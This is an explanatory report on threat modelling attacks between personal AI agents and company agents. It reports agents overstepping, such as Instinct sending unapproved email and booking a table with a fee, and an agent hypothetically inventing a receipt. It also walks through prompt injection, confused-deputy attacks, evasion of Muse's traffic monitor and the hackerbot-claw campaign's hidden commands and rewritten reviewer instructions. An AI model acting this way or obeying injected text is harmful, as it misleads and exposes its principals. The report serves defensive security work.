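# Attacks between AI agents: modelling the threat when personal agents reach company systems

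## What personal and organisational agents are, and how one can attack another

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for somebody, and they have begun to interact with one another. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a person asks a personal AI assistant to find a reliable sedan under $35,000 with a good warranty. The assistant then talks to the AI sales agents of three dealerships.

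Venkit and colleagues, writing for the software company Salesforce, set this scene in the near future, but most of its parts already exist. In October 2026 Matt Schlicht, who works at Meta, shared a recreation of a call in which his agent rang a Volvo dealership, waited 15 minutes on the line and asked about the next free appointment, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026). Many businesses also have AI agents on their customer service lines, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook*.

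Suppose one of the three dealerships is dishonest, or somebody has tampered with its agent. The agent's reply about warranties includes a passage written to look like an order from the buyer, and the buyer's assistant acts on it, disclosing the most the buyer would pay. A buyer's assistant could also attack a dealership, for example by sending a message that leads the dealership's agent to open another customer's loan application. Either would be an *agent-to-agent attack*, in which one agent causes another to act against the interests of the party the second agent works for.

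### The basic terms

An *agent* is a program built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools. A tool is any function the program can call, such as searching an inbox or paying a bill. The agent works in a loop, in which the model receives the goal and the situation so far and chooses an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses another action or stops.

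An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. A *personal agent* acts for one individual through that individual's accounts and devices. An *organisational agent* is an agent that a company or public body runs for its own purposes, inside its systems or facing the public. The dealership's sales agent is organisational, and so is a program that sorts invoices and doesn't deal with customers.

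Personal and organisational agents both use *delegated authority*, the permissions an agent holds because a principal or another agent passed them on. A personal agent can access nearly everything about one person, who probably has no security team. An organisational agent may have access to records about thousands of people, and if it faces the public it has to answer strangers.

The boundary between an attack and ordinary use is not always clear. Brad Birnbaum argues in an opinion piece, *Your Customers Just Got an AI Agent* (2026), that personal agents press companies for refunds and credits more persistently than people do, and that thousands of them exploiting the same loophole would resemble a denial-of-service attack, in which the volume of requests overwhelms a system. Yet each request might be legitimate. A company could reasonably treat such requests as a consequence of vague refund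 policies and reserve the word "attack" for cases where its agent does something the company never authorised. It should choose a definition before it starts counting incidents.

### The personal agents in use in late 2026

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. According to Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks*, Muse connects to Google Workspace, Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Instagram and WhatsApp, and users can tell it to build connectors to other services. It asks for approval before making a purchase or handling sensitive personal data, but not for tasks such as meal planning. Paying subscribers can also have it phone US businesses. Many of those businesses hang up on it, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta’s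 Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*.

More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer use it regularly. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors about a quarter of users engage with it daily, which would be roughly 2.5 million people. Internal Meta data from some weeks after the launch showed more than 3 million people prompting Muse at least once a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The number of accounts still matters for a threat model, because an account that somebody connected to their email and then forgot can remain connected.

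Shopping is the most common use, and people spend an average of $200 per purchase, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. These agents already handle money, so retailers have had to decide how to treat them. Amazon blocked Muse from its site on 20 September, while Shopify chose to build a separate checkout for it.

OpenAI's personal agents are called Dots. They launched in September 2026 for ChatGPT's higher-priced Pro tier, and OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. They are also on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, so a company can have personal agents that no employee sought out. Bonifacic (2026) reported at the launch, in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, that a dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can also control the user's PC.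 More than 10,000 plugins are available, including Gmail, Google Drive and Slack, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. Dots can sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager, and in the US they can pay through ChatGPT's Wallet. The same article gives 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, but those figures cover ChatGPT as a whole, so they are a better guide to how many people could have a dot than to how many use one.

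Instinct, from the startup Spear Street Technology, is much smaller. It is invite-only and has no app. People text or call it, and it manages their inboxes, books travel and shops for them, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026). It passed 100,000 users within weeks of opening its test version in summer 2026, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom cited in Lebanon24's *من شركة ناشئة إلى تقييم 10 مليارات دولار.. ما قصة إنستنت؟*. The company had published no updated total by 22 November.

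OpenClaw is older than the other three and, unlike them, is open-source software that people can download and run themselves. It first appeared in November 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*, and it helped to popularise handing everyday chores to an agent. Because no central operator signs up its users, there is no user count comparable to Meta's, and a company that wants to block or contact OpenClaw agents has no single operator to call.

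So far, personal agents mostly interact with websites or people. According to Inc. Russia, Zuckerberg expects a future in which the agents of friends and relatives solve tasks together and shoppers deal with companies' AI representatives.

### Why an agent can mistake text for an order

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence starts with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request and then whatever the agent has read, such as a web page, an email or a reply from another agent. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token, and the chosen tokens specify the agent's next action.

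Developers do mark where each part of the sequence came from, and they train models to give the developer's and user's words priority over everything else. This helps a lot, but the priority is a tendency the model learned from examples, and nothing in the computation stops words in the email part of the sequence from affecting the action. Developers can't simply cut off that influence, because the agent would be useless without it. An assistant comparing three quotes, for example, has to let the quotes change what it does. But "the warranty lasts five years" and "send the buyer's details to this address" arrive through the same channel, and the model can distinguish them only by their meaning.

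*Prompt injection* exploits this by placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022 after SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Although the attacks are similar, language models have no general equivalent of the defence that stops SQL injection, in which programmers send the database the command and the visitor's text separately. The database then fixes the structure of the command before it handles the text, which it treats only as a value.

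The remaining defence is to make successful attacks rarer, but this protects less than it seems to, because attackers can try many times against an agent that answers the public all day. Suppose an injected message works once in 1,000 tries. If an attacker sends 1,000 messages and each has an independent chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure would probably do better.

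### The confused deputy

Prompt injection explains how an attacker gets an agent to do something, but the rest of the system allows it because of an older problem. In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which ran on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

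Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*, meaning a component with legitimate permissions that someone without them tricks into using them. The dealership's sales agent fits this description well, because it may open any customer's file and it accepts messages from the buyer's assistant, which may open none. If a message gets the sales agent to request a file, the customer database receives a valid request from an authorised program. Stricter password checks on the sales agent wouldn't prevent this, because its password is genuine. The database would need to check on whose behalf the request was made, but many systems lose that information once the agent starts to act.

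AI agents are also worse deputies than Hardy's compiler in one respect, because they take requests in ordinary language and nobody can list in advance every way a request could be worded. The compiler could go wrong only through the few inputs its programmers had given it.

### The lethal trifecta

In 2025, Willison proposed a quick test for whether an agent is open to data theft. The test checks for three conditions, which he called the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send the private data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of theft, even if the model still follows the injected instructions.

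Personal agents tend to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward, because these make them useful. The data can be very sensitive. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports that, during testing, Muse gave out strangers' bank balances in the middle of a chat about fishing. Untrusted content arrives with every email and web page. Muse users can also give their agent its own email address, so they don't have to open their whole inbox to it, but strangers can then write to the agent directly. An agent can communicate outward through something as small as a form field or a sentence spoken on a phone call.

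The test covers only stolen data, but an agent can also do harm by deleting files or spending money. IBTimes Australia's *AI Assistant Startup Instinct Rockets to $2.5 Billion Valuation in Weeks* reports that one investor asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations and it booked a table with a $200 cancellation fee. Nobody had attacked Instinct, but an attacker who could cause such bookings would need no private data to do harm.

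### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a service. Under MCP, a service runs a "server" that lists tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The agent's software adds this list to the model's input. When the model picks a tool, the software sends the request to the server and passes the answer to the model. The descriptions and answers are both text from whoever runs the server, and they enter the same token sequence as the user's instructions.

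The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, is a standard by which agents find each other and exchange tasks. One agent reads another's published description, called an agent card, and sends it a task. The receiving agent can ask for more information, report progress and return a result. Neither agent sees the other's instructions, memory or tools. This lets companies keep them private, but each agent has to judge the other by what it publishes and sends. A2A lets the receiving agent require a login, which identifies the caller but doesn't show that its message is safe to act on.

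Many meetings between agents use neither protocol. When Muse phones a dealership, for example, the two sides speak to each other, so a threat model limited to protocol traffic would not cover the call.

### The four questions of a threat model

A *threat model* is a structured account of what is being protected, who might attack it and how, and what is done about each attack. Security engineers commonly build one around four questions popularised by Adam Shostack, a threat-modelling specialist.

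Answering *What are we working on?* means mapping the agents, the accounts and data they can reach, and the *trust boundaries*, which are the points where data or requests pass between parties that should not trust each other by default. In the car purchase, one boundary is between the assistant and each dealership's agent, and another is between the sales agent and the customer database. People tend to forget the second because the agent and the database belong to the same company.

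The question *What can go wrong?* takes up most of the work. The team names the adversaries and traces how they could attack through ordinary messages, through another agent's borrowed authority, through the protocols agents use to find and identify each other, and from agent to agent across a network. Comparing the result with published frameworks helps to catch what the team overlooked, provided somebody also knows what the frameworks leave out.

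*What will we do about it?* No team can fix everything, so it rates the risks and chooses controls for the worst. The dealership might decide that its sales agent can open a customer's file only after that customer has logged in, so that a confused deputy attack would expose much less data.

*Did we do well enough?* Part of the answer comes from testing, which usually measures the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The rest comes from records good enough to trace an attack afterwards. If the loan application does leak, the dealership will need to find out which message caused the leak and whose agent sent it.

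## Mapping where personal and company authority meet

To map the system at the start of a threat model, the team can draw a box for every agent, mailbox, database and payment system, and an arrow wherever data or a request can travel between two boxes. On each arrow, it writes whose permission allows the transfer. It then marks a trust boundary on every arrow that connects parties with different principals or leads to a receiver with permissions the sender lacks.

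Personal agents complicate the drawing because one program can hold both an individual's authority and a company's. For each arrow that touches a personal agent, the team should ask whose credentials the agent uses, what data crosses, who keeps logs and who can revoke the access. A credential proves to a system who is calling. It may be a password or an access token, which is a string of characters that a service issues after a login and a program then presents instead of the password. Anyone who obtains a token can usually use it until it expires or somebody revokes it.

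The answers depend on how the personal agent connects to the company's systems. Four arrangements cover most cases, and a large company may have all four.

| Arrangement | Credentials | Data that crosses | Logs | Who can revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's own agent connected to work accounts | The employee's work login, or a token issued from it | Work mail, files and calendar entries go to the agent's provider | The employer logs access to the accounts; the provider logs what the agent did | The employee or the employer; only the provider can delete its copies |
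| An outsider's agent dealing with a company's public agent | None at first; the outsider's customer login if the task needs it | Messages in both directions | Both sides log the conversation, and each logs its own agent's actions | The company can block the sender; the outsider can stop the agent |
| A personal agent acting on a company's site through its user's login | The user's customer login | Everything the user could see or order | The company logs a session in the user's name; the provider logs the agent's steps | The user can disconnect the agent; the company can end the session |
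| Agents of many principals in one shared channel | Each agent uses its own principal's | Whatever one agent posts reaches all the others | The channel's operator logs the posts; each provider logs its own agent | The operator can remove an agent from the channel, but only its principal can disconnect its other accounts |

### An employee's own agent on work accounts

An employee who connects an agent to her work mail usually signs in to the mail service and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues a token to the agent's provider and treats the agent's requests as hers. An administrator can often find the agent in a list of connected apps and cancel the token there. But that list may not include an agent that works through her browser or watches her screen. Instinct's terms, for example, allow it to receive screen captures, cursor movements and keyboard inputs, according to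 The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026).

Cancelling a token stops new access but doesn't remove data the provider already has. Claire Vo, who tested Instinct, disconnected it from her Google account and still received a summary of her inbox hours later. When she asked why, the bot said it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches. Another tester, Peter Yang, found that Instinct would not delete his Gmail records until the company added a deletion tool, which it did after public complaints. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes Instinct as having continued to access inboxes after users revoked its access. Vo's account doesn't establish that, because stored copies would explain the summary equally well. The difference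 matters to an employer because continued access would be a fault in the mail service's controls, whereas retained copies are outside those controls. In its terms, Instinct also claims a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store and use what it receives, and an employee probably has no right to grant that licence over her employer's mail.

Nobody has a good figure for how many employees do this. The available surveys mostly asked about AI tools in general, and their sponsors have something to sell:

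- Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 Work Trend Index surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries. Among those who used AI at work, 78% had brought their own tools. Microsoft sells the kind of approved tool that would replace them.
- The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study of trust in AI. Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as putting company information into public tools.
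- Menlo's 2026 report on consumer AI did ask about agents. It found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 29% to cloud storage and 27% to calendars, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Menlo is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. These figures don't separate private accounts from work accounts.

A large company probably has some unapproved agents on its accounts, since many employees already bring in AI tools without asking and many consumers now connect agents to their mail. These findings don't show how many such agents there are. A company would learn more from its own list of connected apps, though that list would miss agents that work through a browser.

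The line between approved and unapproved is also unclear, because an employee could connect a dot to her private mail in ChatGPT Enterprise, which her employer bought.

### What testers found in Muse and other agents

In September 2026 the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed how a program on a Mac could take over a user's Muse account. Muse's Mac app sends dictated speech to a server for transcription, and any program running under the user's login can change which server it uses through an undocumented setting. The next time the user dictates a request, the app sends it to the attacker's server, and the attacker can potentially also obtain the token for the user's Muse account, according to Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a big hit*. Wardle demonstrated attacks that used Muse's existing permissions to write files and take photos.

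The attacker must already be able to run code on the Mac, which is a large precondition. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) reports Wardle's view that a remote attacker could meet it by tricking the user into running a single command. Malicious code running as the user can already do plenty of damage, so the flaw adds less than the headlines implied. It does give the attacker permissions that the user would otherwise have to approve, and perhaps a route to accounts that aren't on the Mac.

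Meta said at the launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because they are kept in separate secure storage (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). This protects against someone talking the agent into revealing a password. It helps much less against an attacker who controls the agent, since the agent can use the accounts without seeing the passwords.

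The security firm NebuSec got past the separation itself. Its researchers had Muse export a malicious web page as a document, which let them run their own code in the agent's environment. They then evaded the monitor on outgoing traffic and extracted the user's conversations and stored memories. They could also alter the memories. Further flaws gave them full control of the user's virtual machine, the cloud computer on which Muse runs, and access to login credentials that Muse itself could not reach. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* adds that the researchers did not show they could move from one user's machine to another's, that Meta fixed the flaws before publication, and that there was no evidence of real attacks.

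A team should redraw its map after any change that moves a trust boundary, as a flaw disclosed by Meta illustrates. Meta paid its largest reward for a reported flaw, $300,000, to a researcher who found a faulty login check about four months before Muse's launch. The check trusted requests carrying a label that only a local component was supposed to add. When Meta moved the system, it introduced a second component, and outside requests could then carry the same label, which the check still trusted. The researcher reached conversations and tokens on test machines that Meta's employees used, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*.

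Meta also paid $90,000 for a way around the filter that hides one-time passcodes in a user's email. Many services email such codes to confirm a login or reset a password. An agent that can read a mailbox may thus get into accounts that nobody connected to it, and the map should have an arrow for each important account. Meta strengthened the safety warning in Muse after a researcher reported a flaw that could have given access to a user's virtual machine, including its emails and files, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*.

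A further concern is prompt injection by email. The security firm Salt Labs tested this on Manus, which, like Instinct, connects to Gmail. When the firm emailed it a hidden instruction, Manus flagged the message as malicious, but the researchers concluded that it had begun to follow the instruction before a separate safeguard stopped it. When they disguised the instruction, Manus ran their code first and warned the user afterwards. The developer has since fixed the flaw. The complaints about Instinct don't show prompt injection. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton found that it had sent an "innocuous" email for her without asking, but no stranger had prompted it.

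Other agents have had mixed results. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* that researchers had tricked an OpenClaw agent with phishing messages. The same month, Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an OpenClaw agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model. All the attempts failed. That is encouraging, but the agent had standing rules never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email's content. An agent that manages somebody's work has to act on email content many times a day, so its owner can't give it such simple rules.

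### An outsider's agent and the company's public agent

In a diagram of a buyer's assistant writing to a dealership's sales agent, the most useful arrows run from the sales agent to the customer files, the calendar and the discount system. Each arrow should show whether the sales agent can use that resource before the customer has logged in.

The company cannot reliably revoke access in this arrangement, because a blocked sender can come back with a new address or phone number. The company may also be unable to tell whether ten conversations come from ten customers or from one person with ten agents.

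### Acting through a customer's login: Amazon v. Perplexity

A personal agent that logs in to a shop with its user's password gets the same access the user would. The user has agreed to this, but the shop may not have. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading US case on whether the shop can keep the agent out.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon from the user's account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not permit this. The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to identify the agent in the user-agent string, a line of text by which a browser identifies itself to a website. If the string had identified the agent, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant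 and still admitted the customer.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On that reasoning, a user's consent isn't enough to authorize an agent's access if the company objects.

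The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, overturned the order on 4 August 2026. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. Judge Smith (2026) wrote in the court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, that the CFAA punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and that to access a computer is to enter it. Smith concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, because the Assistant is a tool and not a person, and the user's browser, rather than Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. Smith added that the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve its ambiguities against liability, and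 that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

The ruling is narrow. The court decided only who had entered Amazon's computers, not whether a user's permission can override a company's refusal. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court had held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Smith distinguished *Power Ventures*, which remains good law.

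The ruling also depends on where the agent runs. Because Muse and Dots run in the cloud, their requests to a shop can come from the provider's machine rather than the user's. Smith expressly left open whether a provider with a different kind of control over its agent might itself access a company's servers. A court could still treat a cloud machine that serves one person as that person's computer, but a threat model shouldn't assume the Comet ruling covers Muse.

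The ruling also doesn't oblige a company to admit anyone's agent. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon has since relied on them. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the August decision in place on 10 September. Ten days later, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, Amazon began blocking Muse with a notice that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use. It then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin thinks both moves rest more on contract law than on hacking law. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a federal judge in California dismissed parts of the amended suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads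 go ahead. The case is still open as of early December 2026.

Amazon's motives are partly commercial. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' credentials, which Meta's launch statement contradicts. But Amazon and Meta are now discussing a deal to admit Muse, and the main issues are search results and advertising, according to AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy; Google Offers Some Transparency*, which cites Fortune. In the Perplexity case, Smith found Amazon's evidence of security risks weak. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon.

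Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* reports that eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's limit or block agents, while Best Buy's terms treat a purchase by a customer's agent as the customer's own. Best Buy's rule is simple to apply, but it leaves the customer responsible if somebody else manipulated the agent. The manipulation may also be hard to prove afterwards, because a wrong purchase is often an ordinary mistake. In a Visa test cited by Realtid, 22 AI models failed about 43% of their shopping tasks, and in more than half of those failures the agent bought something that didn't meet the user's requirements.

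The agent's provider may also receive more than the task needs. Two Comet users sued Perplexity in late November 2026, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. They allege that it collects the address of every page they visit, even after they switch the collection off. No court has yet tested the claim. If it's true, an employee who used Comet at work would be sending Perplexity internal page addresses, which can contain the names of customers or unannounced projects.

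### Agents of many principals in one channel

Suppose a builder, an architect and a client add their agents to one group chat. Each agent has its own principal's permissions and reads what the others post. The client's agent can then receive a message from a party the client has never dealt with, which would never have reached it by email.

Researchers at the security firm Check Point found a shared channel in ChatGPT that no one had meant to create and that, unlike a group chat, users could not see. OpenAI ran each account's code in a separate, sealed-off environment called a container, and these containers could not contact one another. But they all fetched software through the same internal service, where a container could attach notes to a software package and every other container could read them. Check Point used the notes to pass instructions to another account's agent, which read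 the victim's connected Gmail and left the contents where the attacker's session could collect them. The attacker first had to get the victim to use a prompt or a shared conversation that directed the agent to the notes, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. OpenAI has closed this route.

A team drawing its own map can look for the same pattern by listing every place that agents of different principals can both read and write, such as shared calendars, support tickets and document comment threads. Customers can't inspect a provider's internal services, so the map should record the provider's separation of accounts as an assumption.

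### The comparison with employees' own phones

Companies faced a similar problem when employees began reading work mail on their own phones. Many required employees to install management software that keeps work apps and their data in a separate area of the phone, which the company can erase if the employee leaves or loses the phone. It would be natural to extend the same rules to personal agents, which are also private property with company data on them.

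The comparison works for some purposes. In both cases the company can refuse access to its accounts until the employee accepts conditions, and can withdraw access later. The comparison works best for an agent like OpenClaw running on a company laptop, where the company's existing software can find and remove the program.

It fails for agents in the cloud, mainly because the company cannot erase the data they hold. Vo's emails were on Instinct's systems, and no command to her phone would have deleted them. Separating work from private life is also harder. A phone can stop a private app from opening a work file, but people connect an agent to both mailboxes so that it can combine them, and the model then processes both kinds of mail in one sequence of tokens. Finally, when a fraudulent email arrives on a phone, the owner decides whether to act on it. An agent may use her credentials to act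 on the email before she has seen it, and the company's logs would attribute the action to her.

### A worked example: the hotel and the expense claim

An employee is travelling to a conference. Her personal agent reads her private and work email to fit the trip around her meetings. She lets it send routine messages without asking. Commercial products already allow this. Claude asks before sending by default, but users can let it send and forward Gmail messages without approval, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*. The hotel's booking agent writes to her agent about the reservation. Her employer's expense agent accepts claims from her agent and pays any under $500 without human review.

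| Link | Sender | Receiver | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private mail | Her private mailbox | Her agent | A token she granted, which lets the agent read and send |
| Work mail | Her work mailbox | Her agent | A token she granted on her work account, which lets the agent read and send |
| Booking messages | The hotel's booking agent | Her agent, through either mailbox | None; anyone who knows the address can write |
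| Booking changes | Her agent | The hotel's booking agent | Her reservation and the payment card on file |
| Expense claims | Her agent | The employer's expense agent | Her right to claim expenses in her own name |
| Payments | The expense agent | The employer's payment system | The expense agent's own account, up to $500 per claim |

The hotel has no authority over the employer's money, but its booking messages can reach the payment system through the employee's agent and the expense agent. Every request after the first message carries genuine credentials. Trust boundaries lie between the hotel's agent and the employee's agent, and between the employee's agent and the expense agent. There should be another between her two mailboxes, but her agent removes it by reading both.

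If something goes wrong, the employer can cancel the agent's access to the work mailbox and to the expense agent. It can't block the agent's access to her private mailbox or delete the copies of work mail that the agent's provider has kept. The employer's logs will show that she submitted a claim and that the expense agent paid it. Any record of which email her agent read just before submitting the claim is with the agent's provider, and the employer may have no contract with that provider.

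## Naming the adversaries, including agents that nobody told to attack

Suppose the employer in the hotel example pays a false expense claim. A fraudster may have built an agent to submit it. A stranger may have used a booking message to take over the employee's agent. Her agent may have made up a missing receipt because the claim kept failing without one. Or the hotel's agent may have padded the bill, which her agent then passed on. The employer's logs could look much the same in all four cases, but a control that stops one may not stop the others. The team should therefore list adversaries by who intends the harm, if anyone does, and record each one's knowledge, resources and goals.

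| Adversary | Knows | Holds | Wants | A defence that assumes somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent sent to attack | Public facts about the target, plus whatever each failed attempt reveals | Little at first, then whatever it steals | Its operator's aim | Human review that takes hours |
| A personal agent that a third party has hijacked | Whatever its user has shared with it | Its user's genuine logins | The hijacker's aim, often alongside the user's task | Checking that the login is genuine |
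| An agent that oversteps while pursuing its user's goal | The task, and what it finds on the way | Its user's logins, plus any credentials it comes across | To finish the task | Filters that look for injected instructions |
| A company's agent working against a visitor's agent | The company's records, and how earlier visitors' agents behaved | Control over much of what the visitor's agent reads | The company's advantage | Checking that the agent really belongs to the company |

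### An agent sent to attack: hackerbot-claw

On 20 February 2026, somebody opened a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Between 27 February and 2 March, the account attacked projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog, Aqua Security and others.

Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub by opening a pull request, and many projects run automated jobs, called workflows, to check each one. Some workflows have the project's own permissions when they run code from the pull request or copy text from it into a command. Such a workflow is a confused deputy, because a stranger without permission to change the project can get the workflow to change it. Hackerbot-claw looked for this flaw and hid commands in scripts, file names and the names of branches, which are separate lines of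 work on the code.

| Target | Outcome |
|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of software written in Go | The code ran on the fifth and sixth attempts, and the attacker stole a token that could change the project |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | The code ran |
| Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner | The attacker stole a more powerful token and took over the repository |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | The code ran, and the attacker added a harmless change on a side branch |
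| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | The code probably ran, since a step that should take milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes |
| RustPython, a version of the Python language | The hidden command started, but an encoding error stopped it |
| ambient-code/platform | An AI code reviewer refused the attacker's instructions |

*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) gives the number of successes as four, five and six out of seven in different places. Its closing list of results has three confirmed successes, two likely ones (Microsoft and Datadog), one partial success (RustPython) and one failure. Counting the confirmed and likely successes gives five, and adding RustPython gives six. The figure of four probably dates from before Sharma learned what had happened to Trivy. Datadog has since confirmed that the attacker's code ran on its system, so the best count is four confirmed successes,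 one likely, one partial and one failure.

Trivy suffered by far the most damage. Its developers had noted in the workflow that it never executed code from pull requests, but the workflow loaded one of its components from the attacker's copy of the project. It also had access to a token that worked across Aqua Security's whole organisation. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the attacker defaced the project, made it private, deleted 97 releases and published a malicious extension under Aqua Security's name, all in less than 45 minutes.

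Datadog had a similar flaw and lost very little. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that the company's AI system for checking code changes raised an alert about half a minute after the first pull request. The attacker's first command failed, but a second attempt 18 minutes later worked, and the attacker used the workflow's write access to add a harmless change to the repository. Datadog's rules for all its repositories prevented the workflow from altering the main code directly or approving its own changes, and the workflow had no critical secrets to steal. Datadog merged a fix about 11 hours after the first pull request. The alert didn't prevent the second attempt, so the limits on what the workflow could do deserve most of the credit.

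### The attempt to turn an AI code reviewer

In most of the campaign, an automated attacker exploited ordinary software. The attack became agent-to-agent at ambient-code/platform, where Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reviewed pull requests using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Claude Code starts by reading a file of instructions from the project. The workflow took this file from the pull request, which let the attacker replace it with instructions to vandalise the project's front page, save the change and post a comment approving the pull request. Claude refused and warned the maintainers that the file contained an attack. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with the instructions reworded as ordinary project policy. Claude refused again, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

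The project had also limited the reviewer to reading pull requests and posting comments. The reviewer couldn't write files or save changes to the code, so it couldn't have vandalised the page even if it had obeyed the instruction to do so. It could still have posted the false approval, however, and a maintainer who trusted that comment might have merged malicious code by hand.

Datadog also describes two attempts that Sharma doesn't mention. Hackerbot-claw filed two false reports with datadog-agent, another of the company's projects, where a Claude-based agent assigns incoming reports to teams. The false reports contained instructions to relabel every open report and to edit the file that lists who must approve changes. The attacker knew about some of the defensive instructions in the agent's prompt and told the agent to ignore them. The agent refused both times. A team should assume that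 an attacker can find out its agents' instructions, especially when the project is public.

Claude thus refused all four known attempts, but four are too few to estimate how often such an attack would work. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of getting at least one injection past Claude Opus 4.6. Datadog's repository rules also worked, although Sharma concludes that Claude's detection was the only defence that did in the whole campaign. The rules would have worked equally well if an injection had got past the model.

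### How much of the campaign was automatic

Sharma treats hackerbot-claw as an autonomous bot. Cohen, whose employer Pillar Security sells protection for AI systems, thinks a person chose the targets and made the main decisions while a language model wrote the malicious code and opened the pull requests. The evidence for automation is mostly speed. In one case, the account uploaded its first change 11 seconds after copying a project. But somebody started jobs by hand at least ten times, in four sessions. Half an hour after the theft from Trivy, the account began updating its public profile every five hours instead of every 30 minutes, which looks like a person trying to attract less attention.

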